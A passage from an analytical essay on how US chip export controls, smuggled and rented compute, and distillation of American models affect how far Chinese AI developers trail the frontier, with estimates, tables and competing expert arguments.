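Chinese companies bought many American chips before Washington restricted their sale. ChinaTalk estimates that they bought about 198,000 A100s before October 2022. Over the following year, Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, modified chips whose sale to China was stopped by the October 2023 rule. The H800s were nearly as good as H100s and accounted for about a quarter of all the compute China bought legally from abroad. The H20s that Nvidia sold until April 2025 made up almost half.

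This is the best-documented foreign input because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. It also makes the controls harder to judge. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which relied on H800s, show what a Chinese developer could do under the first version of the controls, but not what it could have done under the later, stricter one.

The controls have since made a large difference to the quality of chips on legal sale. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found a 23.6-fold performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips, which recent policy changes could shrink to 3.54-fold. ChinaTalk left H200s out of its total because it could not confirm any orders, but they can now be licensed for China, and large deliveries would raise the total considerably.

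### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the compute inside China, and the top of the range would be more than half.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up publicly alleged cases in which chips had left the legal supply chain, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of the total comes to light, and got 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of black-market sellers that journalists had found in China by the amount each might sell, which gave 700,000.

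The two results agree fairly well, but both depend heavily on guesses about hidden activity. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible. Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors charged employees of Supermicro, a server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers through a front company. In the indictment, they explicitly place only $510 million of those servers in China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but their absence doesn't prove it. Most of the allegations have not yet been tested in court.

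Trade statistics provide separate evidence of smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion discrepancy is consistent with large-scale smuggling. But countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, so the discrepancy supports the other evidence without being sufficient on its own.

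Other estimates of smuggled chips are lower. ChinaTalk estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents, and CNAS estimates about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. CNAS calculated that these chips made up about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%. All the ranges overlap, partly because the later studies borrowed from the CNAS method. Smuggling clearly happens on a large scale, but nobody knows whether it supplies a tenth of China's compute or half.

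### Chips rented abroad

Rented chips are the largest item in ChinaTalk's table and the least certain. ChinaTalk added up known projects in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty among the known projects is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, in the Malaysian state of Johor. American cloud companies would not disclose what share of their compute serves Chinese customers.

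*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives an even wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is everything American cloud companies own minus what American AI developers rent, so it is a ceiling on what could be available, not a realistic estimate. Even ChinaTalk's middle figure, about one million, exceeds the combined computing power of all the chips Chinese companies have made.

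The usefulness of overseas chips for training is disputed. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use them for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader objected that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were probably the bigger obstacle. The reader seems right that the delay matters less. Chips in a training run must exchange data constantly, but they can do that inside one building in Malaysia while engineers direct the run from Beijing.

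In July 2026 the White House said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300s, The Decoder reported. These chips are much more powerful than any that Nvidia could then sell to China. If the White House is right, China's best model at the time depended on American chips that the export controls were meant to keep from Chinese companies.

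Calling the chips "banned" does not establish whether anyone broke the export rules. Exporters needed a licence to supply such chips to a Chinese company, even in Thailand. If one supplied them to Moonshot without a licence, the government failed to enforce its rule. But if Moonshot only rented time on chips that belonged to somebody else, the rental itself was probably legal in July, because of a gap in the rule that BIS tried to close in November. The accusation also comes from a government that was defending its policy. It would be stronger evidence if officials had named the data center, the owner of the chips and the dates of the training run.

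### What distillation can transfer

Distillation gives a developer some of the benefit of another company's computing power without access to its chips. Strictly, it means training a weaker model on the probabilities that a stronger model assigns to each possible next word. Outsiders usually see only the finished text, so Chinese companies are accused of training on large numbers of written answers instead.

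DeepSeek showed what distillation can do by using answers from R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI lists the results on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on the science questions of GPQA. "Active" parameters are those a model uses for each word.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
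| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of its score on GPQA. Training on written solutions seems to improve how a model works through familiar problems much more than it improves broad knowledge, which a small model has little room to store. Distillation can therefore make a model look closer to its teacher on some benchmarks than it is in general.

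Distillation requires little text. Developers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer come very close to the frontier across a broad set of abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. It considers distillation the best single explanation for how developers with little compute keep up.

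Distillation can't supply everything a developer needs. Strong reasoning usually requires a model to practise on many problems and learn from its mistakes, and the developer has to build that training and supply the compute for it. Distillation also can't provide chips for serving customers. An American company can keep its best model to itself, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, leaving outsiders no answers to copy.

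### Evidence that Chinese developers distil American models

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. According to McGuire, all three leading American laboratories have made similar accusations, and so has the White House, in an April 2026 memorandum that described distillation on a massive scale. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of using answers from Claude Fable to improve Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called such practices "IP theft".

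American companies are well placed to detect distillation because they can see which accounts send millions of similar requests. They also have a commercial interest in saying that their rivals copy them. Company logs can show that someone collected answers, but not how much those answers improved the final model.

McGuire cites two signs of distillation in Kimi K3 itself. It often identifies itself as Claude, and its style resembles Claude Fable's. Neither sign is conclusive, because the internet is full of text that Claude wrote, and a model trained on web pages could pick up the name and some of the style without anyone deliberately collecting Claude's answers. A close resemblance to Fable is harder to explain this way, because Fable 5 had been public for only weeks when Kimi K3 came out. That timing also means Fable's answers could probably have shaped only the last stage of Kimi K3's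 training.

The Decoder sees Kimi K3's weak cyber scores as indirect evidence of distillation from Claude. Anthropic's safeguards block requests for advanced attacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of such attacks. A model trained on those answers would be good at coding and office work but poor at breaking into systems, which fits the results of the joint British and American test.

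Other results fit this explanation less well. Kimi K3 was also far behind on the hardest mathematics problems, even though no safeguard blocks answers to them. GLM-5.3 reportedly built attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, whose answers were never available to the public, so Z.ai must have got that ability largely from something other than copied answers. Kimi K3's pattern of scores may reflect what Moonshot chose to work on more than where its data came from.

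Together, the accusations make it likely that some Chinese developers train on American models' answers. The evidence is much too weak to show that these developers would be far behind without those answers.

### How many months each input is worth

No one appears to have published an estimate of how many months each of these inputs takes off the lag. Epoch AI comes closest, but it measures the benefit of distillation in compute, not time.

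ChinaTalk's figures allow a crude calculation for chips. Suppose that every Chinese developer lost the same share of its compute and could not replace it. The added lag would be

added lag = months per doubling × log₂(1 / (1 − share lost))

The effects are modest at two months per doubling, the rate implied by V4 Pro and GPT-5, and three times as large at six months per doubling.

| Chips removed | Share of China's compute | Added lag at 2 months per doubling | Added lag at 6 months per doubling |
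|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled | 16% | 0.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Foreign, bought legally | 16% | 0.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Rented abroad | 36% | 1.3 months | 3.9 months |
| All of these | 68% | 3.3 months | 9.9 months |

The assumptions are unrealistic in ways that affect the estimates. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in Thailand, it would have lost far more than 36% of its training compute without access to rented chips, while a company with its own chips might have lost nothing. The last row is also larger than the sum of the others, because each loss has a larger effect when less compute is left, so even a perfect study could not assign a fixed number of months to smuggling or to rental.

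Distillation could matter more than any of these sources of chips. If it cuts the compute needed by a factor of four, which is one reading of Epoch AI's "several", it is equivalent to two doublings of effective compute, compared with about 1.7 doublings from all the foreign chips together. But the factor of four is a guess about what is possible, while at least some of the chips appear in company accounts.

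McGuire concludes that China is becoming more reliant on American technology. That may be true of Kimi K3, given its size and the chips it allegedly used. The trend for the country as a whole is less clear. Huawei's output is nearly doubling in 2026, but about a third of its new chips still depend on foreign memory. Foreign chips provide about two-thirds of the compute in ChinaTalk's total, so a Chinese developer limited to Chinese chips would have much less compute today.

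## Whether chip shortages slowed Chinese developers

Foreign chips supply about two-thirds of Chinese developers' compute, so rules that cut off those chips should slow the developers. The developers' own statements make a shortage very likely. Comparing the dates of the rules with the measured lag shows no clear effect from any single rule, but the measurements are too rough to detect an effect of a month or two.

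### DeepSeek on its own shortage

The best-known complaint comes from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek. In July 2024 he told the Chinese business site 36Kr that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem, and that money never had been. He had little to gain by exaggerating. His hedge fund financed DeepSeek, which was not looking for investors, and the remark gave American supporters of the controls an argument.

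In the same interview, Liang gave another reason for the lag. He guessed that the best Chinese developers needed twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because of weaker model designs and training methods, and that learning less from the same data doubled this again, to four times as much. If each doubling sets developers back two to six months, weaker methods alone would have put Chinese developers four to twelve months behind, which is as much as the whole lag. DeepSeek has improved its methods a great deal since then, so the difference in compute needed is probably smaller now.

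DeepSeek's technical reports contain more detail about the computing power its models needed than about any shortage of chips. According to the December 2024 report on V3, the company used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train the model on 2,048 H800 chips, the equivalent of running them all for 57 days. The total leaves out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek had reasons to publish a low figure, since it could use the figure to promote the skill of its engineers, and the chips counted were all ones that Nvidia had been allowed to sell to China.

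The December 2025 report on V3.2 is more useful because DeepSeek admitted in it that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models, and attributed this to using less training compute. Companies rarely advertise their weaknesses, which makes the admission more credible. The weakness also fits the later results of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did much better on coding than on expert questions.

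DeepSeek is a less reliable source on how far it trails the frontier. Its report on V4 Pro implied a lag of two months, while the US government's testers found a lag of eight.

By 2026 DeepSeek was raising outside money. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) describes a widely circulated memo of a conversation with investors in which Liang, the company's founder, hoped to use up its funds within half a year if possible. The first outside round had brought in about 50 billion yuan (roughly $7.5 billion), and a second of the same size was under way. If Liang expected to spend that much so quickly, he must have thought there was compute to buy, or at least data centers to build. But the memo is unofficial, and investors want to hear that a company can use their money.

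A lack of money, rather than export controls, could also explain the lag. Huxiu puts the combined yearly revenue of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot at about $2 billion, compared with over $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. Even without controls, the three could not have matched the two American companies' spending on chips.

### Qwen and Zhipu in January 2026

At a conference in Beijing on 10 January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company at most a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. He thought American companies had ten to a hundred times as much compute and could use much of it for research on the next generation of models, whereas Alibaba used most of its own to serve customers.

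Lin's account suggests that not all Chinese companies make up for scarce chips by devoting a larger share of them to research. A start-up with few users may do so, but Alibaba also needs chips for one of China's largest cloud businesses. As a research leader, Lin also had an interest in saying publicly that research was short of compute, because it supported the case for a bigger budget. His complaint was partly about how Alibaba divided its chips, which export rules do not determine.

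Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (Z.ai), warned at the same event that the gap might be widening, despite the impression the latest Chinese releases had given. Zhipu had gone public in Hong Kong two days earlier, raising $558 million at a valuation of $7.1 billion, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*, so his warning risked worrying new shareholders. But such warnings can also help win state support and patient investors.

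Public scores over the next six months did not support Tang's view. On Epoch AI's index, the best new Chinese model trailed by 5.7 months in January and 4.4 months in July. He may have been right about models the public could not use, since Anthropic's staff were already using a version of Mythos Preview in February.

### What companies do when chips are short

Prices and purchases are more reliable evidence of a shortage than speeches. Digit reported that Z.ai raised the prices of its best models several times in 2026, during a price war, which a company with idle chips would have little reason to do. Liu and Osawa's *China's AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip* cites three people with direct knowledge who said the company was considering designing its own chip because compute had become a growing constraint. The article attributes the constraint to soaring demand and the export controls. Demand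 would have caused part of the shortage even without the controls.

By contrast, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* credits the same company with avoiding "brute-force scaling" and relying on local talent and its own technology. A city government promoting a local company would naturally present having few chips as a strength, so this account is not evidence that Z.ai had enough of them.

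Z.ai has been vague about which chips it uses. It called its GLM-5 model highly compatible with chips from Huawei and six other Chinese makers, Digitimes reported, but a model can run on a chip without having been trained on it. A company representative named Zheng did not confirm whether GLM-5.2 was trained on Chinese or foreign chips, according to Digit. A developer that had trained its best model entirely on Chinese chips would have good reason to publicize it, so the silence hints at foreign ones. Concerns about suppliers or American sanctions could also explain the silence.

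Alibaba's warnings deserve some weight because a listed company can get into legal trouble for misleading shareholders. On the day the November 2026 rule took effect, Alibaba said the rule could affect some of its global data center plans and that it was still assessing the consequences (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). But listed companies tend to warn about every risk, and Alibaba's business was growing fast. In the quarter to September, its revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose by 53% and its capital spending by 60%, to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion). It also launched a new flagship model, Qwen4-Max, earlier in the week the rule took effect.

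### Rule dates and the measured lag

If a rule had a large and quick effect, the lag should have grown in the months after it. The table lists the main policy changes alongside the lag, measured on Epoch AI's index unless otherwise noted. It omits the January 2025 diffusion rule, which the government never enforced.

| Change in policy | Lag at about that time | Lag afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First chip rule, October 2022 | No measurement | At least 7 months by October 2023 |
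| Tightened rule, October 2023 | At least 7 months | 14 months in May 2024 |
| Restriction of the H20, April 2025 | About 4 months in January, from the release of OpenAI's o1 to that of DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3 months in July, 6.7 in November |
| Case-by-case licences for the H200, January 2026 | 5.7 months | 4.6 months in April, 4.4 in July, 5.9 on 1 September |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | About 3 months, on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index | Too early to measure |

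The lag rose sharply only once, reaching 14 months in May 2024, when Chinese developers matched GPT-4. That rise began before the US government tightened its chip rule in October 2023, about halfway through the 14 months. The first chip rule is a more likely cause, since it stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China five months before GPT-4 came out. But Epoch AI's series starts in 2023, so there is no lag from before that rule to compare.

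The lag also doubled between July and November 2025, a few months after Washington restricted the H20, but the scores are too imprecise to show that the restriction caused the increase. With Epoch AI's later scores, the November lag is 4.9 months instead of 6.7. By November, the government had also let Nvidia sell the H20 again, and the chip was better suited to serving users than to training models.

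The lag shrank slightly after January 2026, when Washington made licences for the H200 chip possible. Opponents of the controls can't treat this as evidence that the chip helped Chinese developers catch up, because the newsletter ChinaTalk could not confirm that any Chinese company had ordered one.

No rule was followed by a change in the lag that stands out from the noise. This is weaker evidence against the controls than it sounds, because a single lag estimate can easily be off by two months. By the rough calculation in the previous section, losing every foreign chip that China had bought legally would add only 0.5 to 1.5 months to the lag. A rule could have had that effect without it being visible in the table.

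### The delays of November 2026

On 26 November 2026, a week after the remote-access rule took effect, Reuters reported delays at two Chinese developers, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies. In the version printed by The Business Times, two people said Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. GLM-5.5 would have about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released that week instead.

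One of the two people blamed the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation, which had become more effective. Z.ai had since hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year. The same person thought the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and expects that gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses its overseas compute entirely. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, adds that Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027. This fits the company's release dates, since Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026 and Kimi K3 in July, and a twelve-month gap would move K4 from January 2027 to July. A longer gap need not mean a year without progress, however. In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1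 Pro, an upgrade that China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) described as stronger in coding, financial research and 3D design.

Only part of this had happened by the end of November.

| Reported event | Status | Reported cause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 misses its November date | Happened | Partly safeguards against distillation | Two people for the delay, one for the cause |
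| GLM-5.5 slips to early 2027 or later | Possible | Remote-access rule | One person |
| Moonshot's work slows | Happened, by an unknown amount | Safeguards against distillation | One person |
| Moonshot's interval grows to 12 months or more | Expected only if it loses all overseas compute | Loss of rented chips | People familiar with the matter |

The delays so far provide little evidence about the effect of the chip controls. GLM-5.5 had slipped by about a month, and the only cause anyone gave was the work of OpenAI and Anthropic. The November rule had been in force for seven days, too short a time to delay a model due the same month. All the effects that the sources attributed to the rule were still forecasts.

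The sources' motives are unknown. Someone at Z.ai might prefer to blame Washington for a delay that had ordinary technical causes, and someone who wants the rule softened might emphasize the harm it does. Neither company had confirmed the account. But it is unflattering to both, and saying that a model is late because copying has become harder means admitting to copying, which makes that part more believable.

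A third set of claims had no stated source. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that Moonshot had cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. It also reported that DeepSeek's researchers had estimated in October that their lag of three to six months could grow to nine if they lost all access to distillation. That estimate concerns only distillation, but Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put "up to nine months" in a headline together with export controls, so a reader could easily mistake it for a forecast of the chip rules' effect.

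### How much the loss of rented chips could matter

Moonshot is unusually exposed to the new licensing rule because it trains its models on rented chips abroad. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that overseas Nvidia chips were decisive for Kimi K3. The rule's licensing threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s. A cluster that size would need over five months to train Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's November 2025 model, and Kimi K3 is a much larger project.

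A complete cut-off is the worst case, however. Constantin reports that Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to rent chips in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai is less exposed because it has switched on part of its own data center, which runs on Chinese chips.

Twice the interval would not mean twice the lag. Suppose that Moonshot were the only Chinese developer near the frontier. Its lag would be shortest on the day of a release and would then grow daily until the next one, so

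average lag = lag on release day + interval / 2

Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed American models by 4.4 months on its release day, and the lag grows until Moonshot releases a better model. The average lag would be 7.4 months with a release every six months and 10.4 months with a release every twelve. Both figures assume that each new model arrives only 4.4 months behind. A model released after twelve months would have to make up a year of American progress, and with less compute it would probably arrive further behind. The national lag would hardly change, though, if Alibaba or DeepSeek released a better model while Moonshot was waiting for chips.

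Early signs suggest that the rule has changed the market for rented chips. The Business Times reported that Asian data centers were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300, a recent high-end chip, fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19. Lower Chinese demand could explain the drop, but so could new supply, and a few weeks of prices are not enough to distinguish between them.

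### Why before-and-after comparisons settle so little

Stockpiles delay the effect of any chip ban. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s and released them more than a year after the United States had stopped sales of those chips to China. A comparison of the lag just before and just after the October 2023 rule would therefore cover only models trained on chips sold before the rule. Companies also buy extra chips when they expect a ban, so a rule can temporarily increase the supply before reducing it.

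The rules also overlap. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Washington restricted and later released the H20, dropped the diffusion rule and opened the way for the H200. A model from the spring of 2026 may have been affected by all of these decisions, as well as by smuggled and rented chips. Nvidia also suspended some shipments to China in the week of the remote-access rule, as The News International's *US rules target Chinese AI firms with risk of 30% downturn* (2026) noted.

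In late 2026 the larger difficulty is distillation. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese developers of copying American models on an industrial scale, according to Santage's *NSA Names Six Chinese AI Labs Distilling US Frontier Models* (2026). Distillation apparently still worked in October, when, according to a report by The Information relayed by the Thai news site RYT9, Kimi K3.1 Pro and an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had both benefited from the answers of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By late November, safeguards against distillation were reportedly slowing two developers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* treats the chip rule and the safeguards as a single constraint. If the lag later grows, it will be hard to tell how much each contributed.

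The frontier also advances unevenly. GPT-4 suddenly lengthened the lag in 2023. Reasoning models shortened it for a time, because DeepSeek could reproduce the idea within months and with modest compute. Such advances shift the lag by more than any export rule is likely to, and their timing doesn't depend on when the Commerce Department issues its rules.

Nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done without export controls. Researchers often handle this kind of problem by studying a similar country without the policy, but no other country outside the United States has as many strong AI developers as China. European developers can buy Nvidia's chips freely, but they differ from Chinese ones in money, staff and home market, so their progress does not show what DeepSeek would have done with more H100s.

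### What to look for in 2027

The effect of the November rule will be easier to judge than that of earlier rules, because it affects some Chinese developers much more than others. The loss of rented chips should hurt Moonshot more than companies with large data centers in China. Safeguards against distillation also affect all of these developers, though not equally. If Moonshot's releases are delayed and those of its less exposed rivals are not, a chip shortage is the more likely cause. The safeguards would explain delays at all of the companies at least as well as a chip shortage would.

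Models released in the first months of 2027 will be weak evidence of whether chip shortages are slowing Chinese developers, and releases from about June onwards will be a fairer test. Data centers can serve existing customers without a licence until mid-February, and a model trained by then may not appear until the spring. Even a Kimi K4 released on schedule in January would show only that Moonshot had enough compute before the deadline.

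If the lag stayed above eight months through the second half of the year, over several Chinese releases, that would be good evidence that the chip shortage had begun to slow Chinese developers. Between January and August 2026, the lag never exceeded 7.7 months on Epoch AI's index. The evidence would be stronger if Chinese models also stopped getting larger, with developers releasing more stopgaps like GLM-5.4 instead of models with 3 trillion parameters. It would also be stronger if Chinese models fell behind mostly in broad knowledge, which DeepSeek has linked to training compute and which distillation transfers poorly. A single late model would be weak evidence, since developers everywhere miss release dates.

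If developers that had relied on rented chips keep releasing large new models at the usual intervals, four to six months behind American ones, that would count against the rule, but only if the rule had actually reduced their supply. If the Commerce Department grants many licences, Nvidia delivers H200s to China in large numbers, or smuggling grows, a steady lag would show only what Chinese developers can do with American chips. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the rule to limit access to chips in the short term and to give Beijing more reason to develop its own. A lag that grows in 2027 and shrinks later would fit that view.

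A deliberate slowdown by American companies could also distort the comparison. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, discuss how such a slowdown would affect the gap. They distinguish the abilities that Chinese developers build with their own chips, staff and data from those they derive from the United States, through routes such as smuggled chips and distillation. If American progress slowed in 2027, the lag could shrink even while Chinese developers were badly short of chips. Detecting the shortage would then require comparing how fast Chinese scores were rising with their pace in 2026.

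## The case that a lasting lead shows the controls work

Supporters of the controls do not need to trace the effect of any single rule. Their argument concerns the American lead as a whole, and it has four steps:

1. American models have stayed ahead of Chinese ones since the controls began.
2. A developer's compute largely determines how capable its models are.
3. The controls reduce the compute that Chinese developers can get.
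4. The controls therefore help to keep American models ahead.

The conclusion that the controls work follows only if the American lead would have been smaller without them. Supporters make a much stronger case on the facts about chips than on that point.

### Who makes the argument

The best-known version of this argument is Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argued that DeepSeek's success did not undermine the controls. He said that more spending on training reliably produces better models. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model might solve 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. He guessed that better methods cut the cost of reaching each level about fourfold a year, but said companies spend the savings on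 stronger models instead of buying fewer chips.

On that trend, DeepSeek's V3 was not very surprising. Amodei judged that it came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, for much less money. DeepSeek also reportedly owned 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the big American developers had. Some were weaker chips that Nvidia could still sell to China, some had probably arrived before a ban, and some were probably smuggled. He reasoned that DeepSeek would have owned only the best chips without the controls, so the mixture showed that the controls were "actually working and adapting".

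Amodei was more concerned with future models. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but not a hundred billion.

His company, Anthropic, has since stated the fourth step explicitly. In *2028* (2026), published in May, Anthropic called the controls "incredibly successful" and wrote that without them China would have had everything it needed to match or surpass American AI. In July, it called for tighter controls to extend the American lead, which Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, put at six to nine months (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain commercially from the policies it recommends.

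Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) bases his case mainly on chip production. In CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* (2025), he wrote that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, so the American lead rests on compute alone. He called Huawei's low chip output "evidence that the controls are working".

Witnesses before Congress have said much the same. Chhabra (2025) told senators that China "meaningfully lags only on compute". Alperovitch (2026) wrote, "It all comes down to compute." Feith (2026) said Chinese companies routinely admit that they are short of compute.

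### The comparison the argument needs

The effect of the controls is the difference between today's lag and the lag that would exist if the United States had never imposed them. Nobody can observe that counterfactual lag.

Suppose the actual lag is six months. Benchmarks can measure that lag, but not what it would have been without the controls. If it would have been two months, the controls added four. If it would have been six anyway, they added nothing. If it would have been eight, they shortened it by two, because Chinese developers responded to the scarcity by learning to use chips more efficiently.

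The United States was also ahead before the controls began. Chow (2026) reports in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts put the lead at three years or more around the time of the first chip rule, in October 2022. Those estimates were probably too high, since a Chinese model passed GPT-4 only 14 months after OpenAI released it. But even if the lead was smaller, the rule did not create it, and can explain at most why American developers have not lost more of it since.

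Money is the main rival explanation for the American lead. *Why America Wins*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. A fixed budget would then buy about 63% as much compute as it would without the controls. The essay also cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025.

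Chinese compute would need about 0.7 doublings (log₂ 1.6) to make up for the higher price and two to make up for the smaller budget. By this measure, the smaller budget accounts for about three times as much of the shortage as the controls do. At two to six months of lag per doubling, the controls would account for roughly one to four months.

That probably understates the effect of the controls. They limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, no matter what they are willing to pay, and a company that cannot get chips has less reason to budget for them. Still, by McGuire's own figures, American cloud companies are investing seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors.

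Talent is harder to compare. The AI Futures Project notes that China has four times America's population and produces twice as many doctorates in science and engineering, while the United States recruits researchers from around the world. The group can't say which country has the advantage.

The counterfactual is much clearer for chipmaking. According to Gregory Allen's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, reportedly ordered an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in April 2018. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes these machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Under American pressure, the Dutch government blocked the sale, and SMIC has gone without the machine ever since. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that SMIC would otherwise probably have bought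 many more and become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips.

AI Frontiers nevertheless concluded that the limits on chip sales had "not seriously slowed" improvements in Chinese models. Controls can badly damage a country's chip industry without much effect on its best models if developers can get foreign chips some other way.

Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), thinks the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China if Washington had not blocked chip exports. He also warns against casual claims about what would have happened without the controls. China made rapid progress in solar cells and electric cars without facing American export controls, so its progress in another industry doesn't prove that controls spurred it on. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, has suggested for the sake of argument that the sanctions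 may hurt, but that removing them might not change the overall outcome.

### What freer chip sales would change

Several think tanks have modelled what would happen if China could buy more American chips. They measure the effect in computing power and do not convert it into months of American lead.

The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much compute as China from chips made in 2026. Unlimited sales of Nvidia's H200 would cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and on how developers use the newest chips. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than it could make in a year on its own until 2028 or 2029. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* found that the sales allowed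 under the January 2026 rule, about 890,000 chips, would raise China's processing power by over 250%.

At the earlier rate, each doubling of compute corresponds to roughly two to six months of lag. A 250% increase, for example, is about 1.8 doublings.

| Chips sold | Starting point | Increase in compute | Months gained at 2 per doubling | Months gained at 6 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 890,000 H200s | IAPS's baseline for 2026 | 250% | 3.6 | 10.8 |
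| 890,000 H200s | ChinaTalk's total | 32% | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 3 million H200s | ChinaTalk's total | 107% | 2.1 | 6.3 |

The same 890,000 chips appear to change the lag by one month in one estimate and eleven in the other, largely because the estimates start from different totals for China's compute. If those chips are a 250% increase, China would otherwise have the equivalent of about 350,000 H200s. ChinaTalk's estimate, which includes smuggled and rented chips, is eight times that, at 2.8 million. The larger total is the better starting point for estimating the lag, because Chinese developers also train on smuggled and rented chips.

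The observed lag again fits two months per doubling of compute better than six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses the rule of thumb that ten times the compute gives a lead of one to two years. But China has had roughly a tenth of America's compute and trailed by only about six months.

Large legal sales of H200s would therefore probably have shortened the lag by one to two months under the conditions of 2026. But Chinese developers may have caught up so quickly partly because they could train on American models' answers. If American companies stopped this, each doubling of compute could shorten the lag by more months, and the controls could lengthen it by more.

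### When a gap counts as evidence

People can cite the same lag as evidence that the controls work, because China is still behind, or that they fail, because China is close. The lag supports one view over the other only if, before anyone measured it, a lag of that size was more likely under that view.

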